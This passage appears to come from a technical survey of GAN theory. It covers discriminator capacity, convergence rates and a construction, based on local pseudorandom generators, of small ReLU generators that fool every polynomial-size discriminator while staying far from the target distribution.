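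The product of the layers' largest singular values can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, and normalising by it excludes useful networks. The two-unit network for |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but each of its two matrices has largest singular value √2, so the product is 2. Spectral normalisation therefore turns the network into |x|/2 and cuts its advantage on the coin from 1 to ½. Extra width doesn't help at depth 2, because a unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a contributes at most |a·w|/2 to the advantage, and the sum of |a·w| over all units is at most 1 once both matrices are normalised.

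The theory usually assumes a hard limit on Λ. Huang and colleagues note that this limit may be difficult to satisfy in practice, and they leave the analysis of gradient penalties and similar methods to future work.

### Discriminators for one family of generators

Bai et al. avoid the exponential requirement by assuming that the target and every candidate generator belong to a known family. The discriminator class then only has to separate members of that family from one another, a property they call *restricted approximability*. Formally, there must be two increasing functions, both zero at zero, such that for every pair of distributions in the family, the neural distance is at least one function of W1 and at most the other. A small neural distance then implies a small W1 within the family, although the class may fail to separate distributions outside it.

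Their simplest case is Gaussian distributions in d dimensions with bounded means and with standard deviations between σ_min and σ_max in every direction. The discriminators have a single hidden unit, f(x) = ReLU(v·x + b), with v of length at most 1. Up to an absolute constant,

(σ_min/σ_max)·W1/√d ≤ neural distance ≤ W1.

One unit suffices because two different Gaussians always differ in mean or variance along some direction v, and the average of ReLU(v·x + b) depends on both. The factor of √d is lost because the unit measures only one direction. For example, suppose two Gaussians in dimension 100 both have mean 0, but one has variance 1 in every direction and the other has variance 4. Doubling every vector turns the first into the second and moves a typical vector by its own length, about 10, so W1 is about 10. The best single unit has an advantage of about 0.4. This loss of a factor of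 25 is small compared with the 10^68 weights that arbitrary distributions would require.

Bai et al. obtain a similar result for exponential families, in which the averages of a fixed list of statistics determine each distribution. The discriminators are linear combinations of those statistics. *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* describes the general effect of a restricted discriminator family as moment matching, meaning that the generator has to reproduce certain averages of the data. Matching the right averages identifies a distribution within an exponential family, but it leaves an unrestricted generator's distribution almost entirely undetermined.

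For neural generators, the family consists of invertible networks. The input is Gaussian noise with as many coordinates as the output. Every weight matrix is square, the matrix and its inverse are both bounded, and the slope of the activation function lies between a positive constant and 1. A smoothed version of the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, meets this slope condition.

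1. Since each layer has an inverse, the inverse of the whole generator is another network with the same number of layers. It recovers the noise z from the output x.
2. The density of the output at x is the Gaussian density at z times a factor for how much the generator stretches space there. The logarithm of that factor splits into a constant from each matrix and a simple sum from each layer of activations. A network with at most one layer more than the generator, and about as many parameters, can therefore compute log p(x).
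3. For two generators with densities p and q, the discriminator class contains log p − log q. Its gap in average score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q plus that of q from p.
4. The output is a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise, and for such distributions a known transportation inequality bounds W1² by a constant times this sum.

Together these steps show that W1² is at most a constant times the neural distance. The discriminators have at most two more layers than the generator, but their activation functions are the generator's inverse activation, its log-slope and the square, not plain ReLU. With n samples, the statistical error in the neural distance is of order √(d⁴·log n/n) when the noise has a fixed minimum variance. In dimension 100, with constants set to 1, getting W1 down to 0.1 takes about 3 × 10^13 samples, though this number grows only polynomially with d.

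The first two steps use the generator's invertibility. It provides the network that recovers z, and it guarantees that the density exists and that each x comes from only one z. The fourth step requires only that the generator is Lipschitz.

Images are thought to lie near a lower-dimensional surface in pixel space, where their distribution has no density. Bai et al. therefore also treat generators that map k noise coordinates to d > k output coordinates, with no two inputs giving the same output. They add a little Gaussian noise to both distributions, which gives them densities, and optimise over the amount of noise. The resulting modified distance still bounds W1 from above, but the reverse bound is much looser, with W1 raised to the power 1/6.

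They also tested ordinary ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on data from a circle and from a spiral in the plane. During training, they periodically trained a new discriminator from scratch and compared its gap with W1. Both were large early in training and small at the end. This is encouraging for networks the theorems don't cover, but in two dimensions a fairly small network can approximate any Lipschitz function, so the experiment provides little evidence about dimension 100.

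### Convergence rates

The two inequalities concern the true distributions. A GAN in practice has n samples, and the statistical results bound the W1 distance between the target and the generator that training returns. Huang and colleagues bound it by the sum of four errors:

- the amount by which training misses the optimum;
- 2δ, for the discriminators' failure to approximate every Lipschitz function;
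- the smallest neural distance between any available generator and the training set;
- the distance between the training set and the target, in either neural distance or W1, whichever is smaller.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) restates this decomposition, assuming training finds the exact optimum. It stresses the choice in the last item, which keeps the sampling error no larger than it is in W1, even when the discriminator class is very large.

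For an arbitrary target on the d-dimensional unit cube with d > 2, Huang and colleagues obtain an error of order n^(−1/d). Their generator has about n weights and memorises the training set to arbitrary precision, so this is the rate at which a sample of size n approaches the distribution it was drawn from. The discriminators need about √n hidden units, up to logarithmic factors. An error of 0.1 in dimension 100 would require about 10^100 samples and 10^50 hidden units in the discriminator.

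Faster rates require assumptions about the target. In *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, Liang (2018) found the best rate that any method can guarantee when the target's density has s derivatives. Liang acknowledges that Singh and colleagues made the same improvement to an earlier version of the upper bound. The rate's exponent approaches ½ as s grows, but s must be proportional to d to avoid the curse of dimensionality. Liang reaches this rate by smoothing the training data first, which stops the generator from copying individual samples.

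Chen, Liao and colleagues analysed GANs in which both networks use ReLU and have explicitly chosen sizes. They assumed that the data fill a bounded convex set with a smooth density that stays above a positive constant. Convexity ensures that a smooth map from the noise to the data exists, and the generator approximates this map. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard, 2023) shows that GANs can reach the best possible rate, up to logarithms, for data on a k-dimensional surface. The values below leave out constants and logarithms.

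| Result | Assumption about the target | Order of the error in W1 | Value at n = 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | lies in the unit cube | n^(−1/d) | 0.81 for d = 100 |
| Chen, Liao and colleagues | smooth density, bounded below, on a convex set | n^(−1/(d+2)) | 0.82 for d = 100 |
| Liang (best possible) | density with s derivatives | n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d)) | 0.67 for d = 100, s = 1; 0.15 for s = 10 |
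| Huang and colleagues | lies on a set of dimension k | n^(−1/k) | 0.13 for k = 10 |
| Stéphanovitch and colleagues | smooth, regular image of a k-dimensional torus | n^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)) | 0.03 for k = 10, s = 1 |

Low-dimensional data greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but not necessarily the size of the discriminator. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, the number of hidden units grows as n^(d/(2k)), where n is the number of samples, d is the dimension of the space containing the data, and k is the intrinsic dimension of the data. With d = 100, k = 10 and a billion samples, that is about 10^45 units.

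Stéphanovitch and colleagues use much weaker discriminators but need more assumptions. The map from the torus to the data has to be one-to-one and must not flatten any direction, and its image must not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. If both the target and the generator satisfy these conditions, a small gap for very smooth discriminators implies a small W1. A single discriminator class then gives the best rate for both W1 and a range of distances defined by smoother test functions. They consider it an advantage that small classes cannot distinguish a discrete distribution from a smooth one, because the discreteness of the training set then does not affect the discriminator. The memorising generator fools small discriminators for the same reason, but their assumptions exclude it from the generator class.

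Liang also proves a polynomial rate for networks similar to those of Bai et al. The generator uses leaky ReLU and square matrices of full rank, the target comes from a generator of the same kind, and the discriminator has two more layers than the generator. The squared total variation distance (also called statistical distance) is at most of order √(d²·L²·log(dL)·log n/n), if the generator supplies at least n samples of its own. Full rank is a milder condition than a bound on the inverse matrices, but the generator still has to be invertible.

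*Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (2026) extends the analysis to distributions that depend on an input, and *Extended Wasserstein-GAN Approach to Causal Distribution Learning* (2026) extends it to causal problems.

### Generators outside the guarantees

Invertibility fails for ordinary ReLU generators. For example, with one noise coordinate z, the generator ReLU(z) outputs exactly 0 half the time. Its output has no density at 0, so log p − log q is undefined there and the first step of Bai et al.'s argument fails. A generator that maps many inputs to one output may still have a density, but computing it at x means summing contributions from every input that maps to x. There can be exponentially many such inputs, and no small network is known that finds them in general.

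Stéphanovitch and colleagues have a theorem with the same rate for smooth maps that need not be one-to-one. But its discriminator class contains the best possible discriminator for each pair of generators in a fine net, and they say this class can't be computed in practice. The construction again uses restricted approximability, but without giving a network to implement the discriminators.

A generator with few distinct outputs violates even more of the assumptions. If its seed consists of m random bits, it has at most 2^m outputs, so its distribution has no density, let alone one that stays above a positive constant on some region. Chen and colleagues call a target *diverse* if every distribution on a given number of points is far from it in W1. Their bound for the cube implies that every generator with a seed of up to 122 bits is at distance at least ½ from the uniform distribution on [0,1]^100.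 Huang and colleagues' theorem covers such generators, but only with discriminators of exponential size.

The positive results for polynomial-size discriminators therefore do not rule out a generator that hides a short seed behind a function that is hard to invert. Bai et al. gave this as their reason for restricting the generators, because an arbitrary network can probably compute pseudorandom functions, which no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from random ones.

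## A constant-depth generator that fools every polynomial-size discriminator on bit strings

A generator that hides a short seed in this way can be very small. Chen and colleagues prove this first for strings of signs. The seed consists of m independent fair signs, each +1 or −1, and the target is the uniform distribution on strings of d signs, where d is much larger than m. If local pseudorandom generators exist, then for every constant c > 1 there is a sequence of generators with d ≥ m^c outputs and these properties:

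- Each output coordinate is a ReLU network whose depth, size, Lipschitz constant and bit precision stay constant as m grows.
- Every discriminator for which these four quantities grow at most polynomially has negligible advantage, meaning an advantage smaller than one over any polynomial once m is large enough.
- The W1 distance between the generator's output and the target stays above a positive constant.

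A network with d seed signs can generate the target exactly by copying its seed to the output. The fooling generator has only m seed signs, so it misses almost all of the target's strings, yet no polynomial-size discriminator can distinguish its output from the target.

### The local PRG assumption

A function from m signs to d signs is k-local if each output depends on only k of the m inputs. Cryptographers call the rule that turns those k signs into an output a predicate. Chen and colleagues assume that there are constants c > 1 and k, and a family of k-local functions G_m with d(m) outputs, such that

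1. d(m) ≥ m^c for all sufficiently large m, and
2. the family fools all polynomial-size Boolean circuits within some negligible function of m, when the seed and the target are both uniform.

The number k must not grow with m. If k is 5, each output depends on only five signs of the seed, even when the seed has a million. It is not obvious that a function this restricted can be pseudorandom. Applebaum (2012) explains in *Pseudorandom Generators with Long Stretch and Low Locality* that constant locality is achievable under standard assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, if the output is only slightly longer than the seed, with d = m + m^(1−δ). Nobody knows how to derive polynomial stretch, d ≥ m^c, from those assumptions. Cryptographers believe it is achievable mainly because specific candidates have withstood several broad families of attack.

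The assumption concerns one fixed function for each m, and the circuits may be tailored to that function. The assumption doesn't require a procedure for finding these functions, so the theorem's generator is only as explicit as the local PRG it uses.

The assumption is that local PRGs exist for *some* c > 1, and composing them extends this to *every* c > 1, as the theorem requires. If a local PRG stretches m signs to m^1.3, feeding its output into the next member of the family gives m^1.69, and a third round gives about m^2.2. With k = 5, each final output depends on at most 5³ = 125 seed signs, which is still a constant. The composition remains pseudorandom because a circuit that detected the final output would either break the last PRG or, combined with the later rounds, break an earlier one. The advantages at the three rounds add up, and a sum of three negligible functions is negligible.

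### Goldreich's construction and the tri-sum-and predicate

The leading candidates all follow a design that Goldreich (2000), in *Candidate One-Way Functions Based on Expander Graphs*, proposed for a slightly different purpose. Choose d subsets S_1, …, S_d of the seed positions, each of size k, and a single predicate P. The ℓ-th output is then

y_ℓ = P(the seed signs at the positions in S_ℓ).

Goldreich wanted a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, and used as many outputs as inputs. P alone is easy to invert because k signs have only 2^k combinations, so any difficulty must come from how the subsets overlap. If each subset is a window of k consecutive positions, one can recover a seed by working from left to right and keeping a short list of possibilities. Goldreich therefore took the subsets from expander graphs, in which any moderately large group of subsets covers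 many different positions.

The predicate matters as well. Chen and colleagues use the five-bit "tri-sum-and" predicate, or TSA:

P(x_1, …, x_5) = x_1·x_2·x_3·(x_4 ∧ x_5).

With −1 standing for a bit of 1, the product of signs is the exclusive-or of the bits, and x_4 ∧ x_5 is −1 only when both signs are −1. For example, if the signs are +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, the first three multiply to +1 and the AND of the last two is −1, so the output is −1. Flipping x_1 always flips the output, so each output is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Affine discriminators therefore have no advantage, as in the coin example.

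The AND in P keeps the outputs from being linear functions of the seed, which a small discriminator could tell apart from random bits. Suppose P were just the product of all five signs, with m = 50. In terms of bits, each output would be a linear function of the seed, and any 51 linear functions of 50 bits include a nonempty group that sums to zero modulo 2. The product of the corresponding outputs would always be +1, whereas for random signs it averages 0. Because the product of several signs is a zigzag function of their sum, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of at most 51 units could compute it and achieve an advantage of 1. The three-bit toy generator with output u1, u2 and u1·u2 fails for the same reason.

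With the AND included, each output also contains a product of two seed bits. Treating all 1,225 such products as extra unknowns gives 1,275 in total, so this attack is certain to work only with at least 1,276 outputs. TSA also agrees with x_1·x_2·x_3 on three quarters of its inputs. Applebaum's *The Cryptographic Hardness of Random Local Functions* describes an attack that needs fewer outputs, using such correlations to recover the seed once the number of outputs reaches the order of m^1.5. TSA on its own can therefore be secure only below that length, and larger values of c need a different predicate or composition.

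Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2017) recount in *Minimizing the Complexity of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* that Goldreich's construction is insecure if its predicate takes four or fewer bits and the stretch is polynomial.

Chen and colleagues describe the subsets as drawn at random, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for a negligible advantage. If two subsets coincide, their outputs are always equal, and a discriminator can detect the generator by comparing them. For m = 50 and d = 200 there are 2,118,760 possible subsets, so the chance that at least two coincide is about 0.9%. This chance falls as m grows, but only like one over a polynomial. Applebaum notes that the random collection therefore can't have a negligible advantage on average, whatever the predicate, and that nobody knows how to sample good enough subsets with only a negligible chance of failure.

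One solution is to fix a good choice of subsets for each m without specifying how to find it, which the assumption's wording allows. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) also defines its version of Goldreich's generator with a fixed family of subsets. But it isn't enough to choose subsets with good expansion. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) constructs excellent expanders on which another prominent predicate, XOR-MAJ, fails to be pseudorandom.

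### Writing the predicate as a ReLU network

The proof has to turn the local PRG into a ReLU network. For a product of two signs, the toy generator's identity

x_1·x_2 = |x_1 + x_2| − 1

is enough. If the signs agree, their sum is ±2 and the right-hand side is 1. If they differ, the sum is 0 and the right-hand side is −1. The absolute value takes two ReLU units.

The result is again a sign, so the next layer can multiply it by another one in the same way. The AND is even cheaper, since x_4 ∧ x_5 = 1 − ReLU(−x_4 − x_5). A sign that has to wait for a later layer passes through one unit, as ReLU(x + 1) − 1. TSA then needs three hidden layers:

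1. Four units compute x_1·x_2 and x_4 ∧ x_5, and pass on x_3.
2. Three units compute x_1·x_2·x_3 and pass on x_4 ∧ x_5.
3. Two units multiply these together.

Each output uses nine units. All the weights are −1, 0 or 1, and the constants are at most 2 in absolute value. The output changes at a rate of at most 1 in each of its five inputs, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most √5.

For an arbitrary predicate on k signs, Chen and colleagues use the fact that every function of k signs is a weighted sum of products of subsets of them. TSA, for example, equals

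½·(x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_5 − x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5).

There are at most 2^k products, and each takes at most 4k units, so the resulting network has size of order k·2^k. Its depth is k, and its Lipschitz constant is at most exponential in k. All three quantities are constant because k is constant.

Chen and colleagues tried the construction against trained discriminators at m = 50 and d = 200. At that size the whole TSA generator has 1,800 hidden units, and each seed sign feeds into 20 outputs on average. The memorising generator had to be larger than the discriminators it fooled, but this one can be smaller. The discriminators may have m^10 or m^100 units and as many layers, as long as the exponent stays fixed while m grows, and the generator doesn't need to grow in response. Chen and colleagues stress this because one might have hoped that a discriminator somewhat larger than the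 generator could always catch it.

### How far the output is from uniform

An m-sign seed has 2^m values, so the generator has at most 2^m different outputs among the 2^d strings of the target. Two different strings of signs are at least 2 apart, since they differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. The fraction of the target's mass that lies outside the generator's outputs is at least 1 − 2^(m−d), and all of it has to travel at least 2. Therefore

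W1 ≥ 2·(1 − 2^(m−d)).

For m = 50 and d = 200, this is less than 2 by about 10^(−45). The argument applies to every function of the seed, pseudorandom or not.

A distance of 2 is small in this space. Opposite corners of the cube are 2√200 ≈ 28.3 apart, and two independent uniform strings, which differ in about half of their coordinates, are typically 20 apart. If 2 were the true distance, changing about one sign per string would turn the generator's distribution into the target. Chen and colleagues need only a positive constant for their theorem, but the generator's distribution is much further than 2 from uniform.

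To see why, count the strings that lie near an output as well as the outputs themselves. The number of strings that differ from a given one in at most r places, known as the volume of a Hamming ball, is

V(d, r) = C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, r),

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of d. The balls around all the outputs together contain at most 2^m·V(d, r) strings. For d = 200 and r = 42, V is about 2^144.9, so the 2^50 balls cover at most 2^194.9 of the 2^200 strings, or 2.9%. The remaining 97.1% differ from *every* output in at least 43 places. Strings that differ in 43 places are 2√43 ≈ 13.1 apart, so W1 is at least 0.971 × 13.1 ≈ 12.7. Summing over all r instead of picking one raises this to 13.3.

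W1 is also at most 20, because one could move each generated string to an independent uniform string. So the distance is between 13.3 and 20, which is at least 47% of the cube's diameter. By this standard the generator is bad. Making its output uniform would require changing more than a fifth of the signs on average.

The gap between the two bounds grows with the dimension. When d = m^c with c > 1, the seed length becomes a vanishing fraction of d, and almost every string differs from every output in almost half of its places. The covering bound then approaches √(2d), which is also the upper limit and is about 71% of the diameter. The simple bound stays at 2, so it shrinks to zero as a fraction of the diameter.

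The counting also shows that polynomial stretch makes W1 large compared with the diameter of the cube. A generator with a single extra output already has W1 ≥ 1 by the simple bound. A local PRG with only slightly more outputs than seed signs, which follows from more standard assumptions, would therefore be enough for a W1 above a constant, provided it is a single function that fools circuits. However, for m = 1,000 and d = 1,032, covering guarantees a distance of only about 3.8 in a cube of diameter 64.

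### From a discriminator to a circuit

It remains to show that no polynomial-size ReLU network has more than a negligible advantage. The assumption is about Boolean circuits, which output a yes or a no, but a discriminator outputs a real-valued score, so the proof converts the score into a yes if it exceeds a threshold t and a no otherwise.

Let f be a discriminator with Lipschitz constant Λ, let y be a uniform string and let x be a random seed. The difference between the average scores is the total difference between the probabilities of exceeding each threshold:

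E[f(y)] − E[f(G(x))] = ∫ (P[f(y) > t] − P[f(G(x)) > t]) dt.

If the scores were spread over a very wide range, the integral could be large even though the two probabilities were almost equal at every t. Chen and colleagues rule this out with a concentration argument. Flipping one sign of y moves y by a distance of 2, so the score changes by at most 2Λ. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of many independent variables is rarely far from its mean if no single variable has much influence on it. Here, the score typically deviates from its mean by at most order Λ√d. The scores of generated strings also concentrate, because f(G(x)) is a function of the m independent seed signs and G has a modest Lipschitz constant.

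Nearly all of the integral therefore comes from a window of polynomial width. If the discriminator's advantage is α and the typical deviation is σ, the window contains a threshold for which the probability of exceeding it differs between the two distributions by about α/σ, up to logarithmic factors. When α is at least one over a polynomial, so is this difference.

On strings of signs there is a shortcut that gives explicit constants. All strings lie within 2√d of one another, so all scores lie in an interval of width 2Λ√d. If no threshold separates the distributions by more than δ in probability, then

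advantage ≤ 2Λ√d·δ.

For d = 200 and Λ = 1, a discriminator with an advantage of 0.1 must have a threshold at which the probabilities differ by at least 0.1/28.3, or about 0.35 percentage points. That is small, but a negligible difference stays negligible when multiplied by a polynomial factor.

The last step is to compute the threshold test with a circuit. This step needs the bit precision τ in the definition of the discriminator class, which ensures that the weights of f have polynomially many bits. The inputs are strings of signs and need no rounding, so a circuit can evaluate the network layer by layer in exact arithmetic. The multiplications and additions in each layer lengthen the numbers, but Chen and colleagues show that every intermediate value still has polynomially many bits. One can round t to a similar precision without changing the outcome of the test, then build t and the weights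 into the circuit as constants. If f distinguishes the generator's output from uniform strings, so does this polynomial-size Boolean circuit, which contradicts the assumption.

The factor 2Λ√d is also why a weaker form of the assumption would not be enough. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) assumes only that no efficient algorithm has an advantage above 1/3 against a randomly chosen function of Goldreich's type. That is enough for its results on learning, but here a δ of 1/3 would only bound the advantage of a discriminator with Λ = 1 and d = 200 by about 9. If δ is negligible, 2Λ√d · δ is also negligible for every polynomial Λ and d.

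One discriminator that wins measures the distance from a string to the nearest possible output. It has Lipschitz constant 1, scores 0 on everything the generator produces, and averages at least 12.7 on uniform strings. A discriminator that stores every possible output, with one ReLU unit for each, also wins, but for m = 50 it takes up to 2^50 (about 10^15) hidden units, and each additional seed sign doubles that number. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) notes that faster attacks on local PRGs are known, though they still take more than polynomial time. The theorem concerns growing m and gives no guarantee for m = 50 specifically.

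Unlike the memorising generator, the local generator has exponentially many possible outputs and stores only a rule for computing them. Anyone who has the seed can quickly check that it produces a given string. Without the seed, a discriminator must determine whether 200 overlapping equations in 50 unknown signs have a solution, and the assumption implies that no polynomial-size network can do this reliably.

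### Why not start from an ordinary PRG

The existence of PRGs is a weaker assumption than the existence of local PRGs, and it follows from the existence of any one-way function. An ordinary PRG would also have a short seed and fool polynomial-size circuits, so the counting and threshold arguments would still apply to its outputs, but it would be harder to write as a neural network.

A polynomial-size circuit can have a depth that grows with m. Replacing each gate with a few ReLU units, as above, gives a network that computes the right answer on exact signs, but its slope between the signs can grow with every layer. In the formula |a + b| − 1, the slope can double if a and b come from the same earlier gate, because their changes add up. A circuit with 100 such layers can reach a slope of 2^100, or about 10^30. Chen and colleagues point out that the generator would then come from a class with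 exponential Lipschitz constants, while the discriminators are limited to polynomial ones. The result would be less interesting, since practitioners limit the discriminator's class and might reasonably expect a generator of comparable complexity. The steep slopes would also cause problems once the seed is Gaussian noise, which can fall between the two signs.

A local PRG avoids this because its depth is constant. The slope of each output of the TSA generator never exceeds √5, however long the seed is.

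The objection has less force against PRGs that have shallow circuits. Applebaum mentions constructions with long stretch and provable security in TC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits. A steep ReLU ramp can imitate a threshold gate, and with constant depth and suitably bounded weights, the product of the slopes stays polynomial. Such a generator would also have constant depth, but the number of units needed to compute each output would grow with m instead of staying fixed. These constructions also choose public parameters in advance, such as a large composite number, and a circuit tailored to one fixed number could have its factors built in. Using them here would therefore take a further argument, whereas a local PRG of the assumed kind fits the proof directly.

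## Extending the construction to Gaussian noise and continuous data

GANs rarely take random signs as input or produce them as output. Their noise is usually Gaussian, and their data are vectors of real numbers, such as pixel brightnesses. The main theorem of Chen and colleagues covers this setting. Its target is the distribution that some ReLU network H produces from r independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and the fooling generator's seed consists of m independent Gaussian numbers. The proof keeps the local PRG from the theorem on bit strings and adds a conversion on either side of it:

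m Gaussian numbers → m signs → r·n pseudorandom signs → r numbers between 0 and 1 → output of H.

They first prove a version whose seed still consists of signs, which needs only the last three arrows, and then add the first.

### From signs to numbers between 0 and 1

A group of n signs becomes a number if one reads +1 as the binary digit 1 and −1 as the digit 0:

u = (x_1 + 1)/4 + (x_2 + 1)/8 + … + (x_n + 1)/2^(n+1).

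For n = 10, the signs +, −, +, +, −, −, −, −, −, + give u = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/1024, or about 0.6885. Ten independent fair signs make u uniform on the 1,024 multiples of 1/1024 from 0 to 1023/1024. Spreading the mass at each multiple evenly over the interval up to the next one gives exactly the uniform distribution on [0,1], and no mass moves further than 1/1024.

The TSA generator with m = 50 and d = 200 outputs 200 signs, enough for 20 such numbers. The conversion is affine, so it needs no hidden units. If the signs were truly random, the 20 numbers would be uniform on a grid of 2^200 points in the cube [0,1]^20, and their distribution would be within W1 distance 0.0026 of the uniform distribution on the cube. A discriminator with Lipschitz constant Λ can therefore gain an advantage of at most 0.0026·Λ from the rounding.

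For a steep discriminator that is no protection. The function

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying T eleven times in a row gives a zigzag that equals 0 at every multiple of 1/1024 and averages ½ on uniform numbers. This network has only 22 hidden units and a Lipschitz constant of 2,048. It detects ten-digit numbers with advantage ½, however good the PRG is.

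Each additional digit doubles the slope that the zigzag needs. Letting n grow slightly faster than log m, for example as (log m)², is therefore enough to make the required slope eventually exceed every polynomial. The PRG must then output r·n signs, which is possible because the theorem on bit strings allows any polynomial stretch.

### Passing pseudorandom signs through another network

The 200 signs are only pseudorandom, but turning them into numbers and feeding those numbers through H does not make them easier to distinguish from truly random signs. This follows from a lemma about pushforwards (the distributions obtained by feeding random inputs through a fixed function). Let p and q be distributions and J a network. If a discriminator f distinguishes J(p) from J(q), then f(J(x)) distinguishes p from q with the same advantage, and it is itself a ReLU network.

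What remains is to check how complex the composition is. Suppose discriminators of depth L, size S, Lipschitz constant Λ and precision τ have an advantage of at most ε between p and q. Suppose also that each of J's r outputs is a network of depth L′, size S′ and Lipschitz constant Λ′. Then the advantage between J(p) and J(q) is at most

2·Λ′·√r·ε

for discriminators with depth L − L′, size S − r(S′ + 1), the same Λ, and about log₂(Λ′√r) fewer bits of precision. The factor Λ′√r appears because composing f with J can make it that much steeper, so one has to scale the result down to fit the original class. Chen and colleagues divide by a power of two to keep the weights' digits under control, which costs the other factor of 2.

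Each use of the lemma slightly weakens a discriminator class with fixed bounds, but not the class of all polynomially bounded networks, because polynomial bounds on depth, size and precision stay polynomial when polynomial amounts are added. The proof can therefore apply the lemma to the binary expansion and then again to H.

The lemma's bound is loose in the example, because the groups of ten signs don't overlap and the conversion shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √12. So if discriminators with Λ = 1 have an advantage of at most ε on the signs, their advantage on the 20 numbers is at most 0.29·ε, plus 0.0026 for the rounding. The conversion also merges with the first matrix of f, so the composition has no more hidden units than f.

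The fooling generator thus contains the target's own generator H. The only thing wrong with it is the noise that H receives.

### From Gaussian noise to signs

Taking the sign of each Gaussian number would give perfect random signs, but the sign function jumps at 0 and a ReLU network is continuous. The proof replaces the jump with a clipped ramp, much like those in the memorising generator:

h(x) = ReLU(x/ξ + 1) − ReLU(x/ξ − 1) − 1.

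This is −1 below −ξ, 1 above ξ, and x/ξ in between.

A standard Gaussian variable lies between −ξ and ξ with probability at most 0.8·ξ. With 50 of them, the chance that any falls on the sloping part of its ramp is at most 40·ξ. If none does, the ramps output exactly uniform signs and the generator behaves as before. In the example, the output stays inside the cube even when a seed coordinate lies between the two signs. The cube's diagonal is 4.47, so switching to Gaussian noise changes the output distribution by at most 40·ξ × 4.47, or about 179·ξ, in W1. With ξ = 10^(−6), that is less than 0.0002. For a general generator with Lipschitz constant Λ″ in each of its d outputs, Chen and colleagues bound the change by Λ″·ξ·√(2m³d/π) and choose ξ to make this at most ε. The argument works for any symmetric noise that rarely falls close to its centre, including uniform noise.

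The argument for a large W1 could have failed with continuous noise. A seed of 50 signs gives the generator at most 2^50 outputs, but a single real number can carry any amount of information. *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks* (Bailey and Telgarsky, 2018) constructs a generator that turns one uniform number into a point on a zigzag curve that nearly fills a cube. For the unit square, the paper's bound gives a W1 error of about 1.4 × 10^(−10) with 120 nodes in ten layers. So a seed with few coordinates doesn't by itself force a generator to be far from its target. The fooling generator is far from its target because the ramps discard nearly everything about each Gaussian number except its sign.

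### Targets that no list of 2^m points can imitate

For a general H, the W1 gap must come from the assumption that the target is diverse. Chen and colleagues call a distribution (N, β)-diverse if its W1 distance from every distribution on at most N points is at least β. The N points can be anywhere and can have unequal probabilities. The smallest such distance is usually called the optimal quantization error, as in Boedihardjo's *Optimality of empirical measures as quantizers* (2025). If the target is (2^m, β)-diverse, the output distribution of any function of m signs is at least β away from it in W1.

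A target is diverse if no small ball holds much of its mass. Suppose every ball of radius ρ holds at most a fraction α. The covering argument used for bit strings then gives

W1 ≥ ρ·(1 − N·α).

The uniform distribution on a box qualifies because balls in high dimensions have very little volume. The general bound for the box, which gave 122 seed bits in dimension 100, applies only to lists of one point in dimension 20, but smaller balls still work. In 20 dimensions, 2^50 balls of radius 0.18 cover at most 3.7% of the cube, which gives W1 ≥ 0.17. Combining all radii raises the bound to 0.20, so the example's output is at least that far from uniform. This is about 80 times the distance it would have with 200 truly random signs. For scale, two independent points in this cube are typically about 1.8 apart.

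Choosing the points cleverly doesn't help much. Boedihardjo recalls that for distributions with a density in d > 2 dimensions, the error falls like N^(−1/d) under mild conditions, both for the best N equally weighted points and for N random samples. In 20 dimensions, halving the error takes 2^20 times as many points, which requires 20 more seed signs.

The other worked-out family of targets is random leaky ReLU networks applied to uniform noise. Each layer has at least 10% more outputs than inputs, and its weights are independent Gaussian numbers. The activation multiplies positive numbers by 1 − λ and negative numbers by λ, with λ at most ½, so two ordinary ReLU units can compute it. A random matrix with more rows than columns almost certainly shrinks no direction to zero, and the activation reduces the difference between two numbers by a factor of at most 1/λ. Outputs that are close together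 must therefore come from inputs that are fairly close together, so the network cannot squeeze the spread-out uniform noise into a few small balls. For constant depth and constant λ, with r uniform inputs and a number of outputs proportional to r, the target is diverse against 2^(c·r·log r) points for some constant c > 0, with high probability.

The gap β is a constant here, but it can be very small. A random matrix with 10% more rows than columns can shrink a vector by a factor of up to about 21. For two such matrices and λ = 0.2, the argument guarantees only that W1 is at least about 0.00007. This bound applies the worst-case shrinkage to every direction, so the true distance is probably much larger.

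Chen and colleagues also expect any reasonable distribution of real images to be diverse, because it isn't concentrated around a few unique images. They are surely right about a few images, but the theorem requires diversity against 2^m images. Whether real images meet this requirement depends on their intrinsic dimension, which *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) defines as the number of variables needed to describe the distribution. *MGPO* (2026) cites a range of 26 to 43 for images on the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Such estimates are fragile. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), one estimator gives 24.9 for ImageNet's koala photographs and 72.2 for the same photographs after contrast normalisation.

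If the rate N^(−1/d) holds with the intrinsic dimension in place of d, then 2^50 points reduce the error to between 0.26 and 0.45 of its original size for dimensions from 26 to 43. With 2^500 points the factor is at most 0.0003, and even for dimension 72 it is only 0.008. So image distributions are plausibly diverse against short seeds but not against long ones. This makes the theorem hard to apply to images, because it guarantees security only as the seed grows. In the theorem the target grows with the seed, but the distribution of koala photographs is fixed.

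### The final parameters

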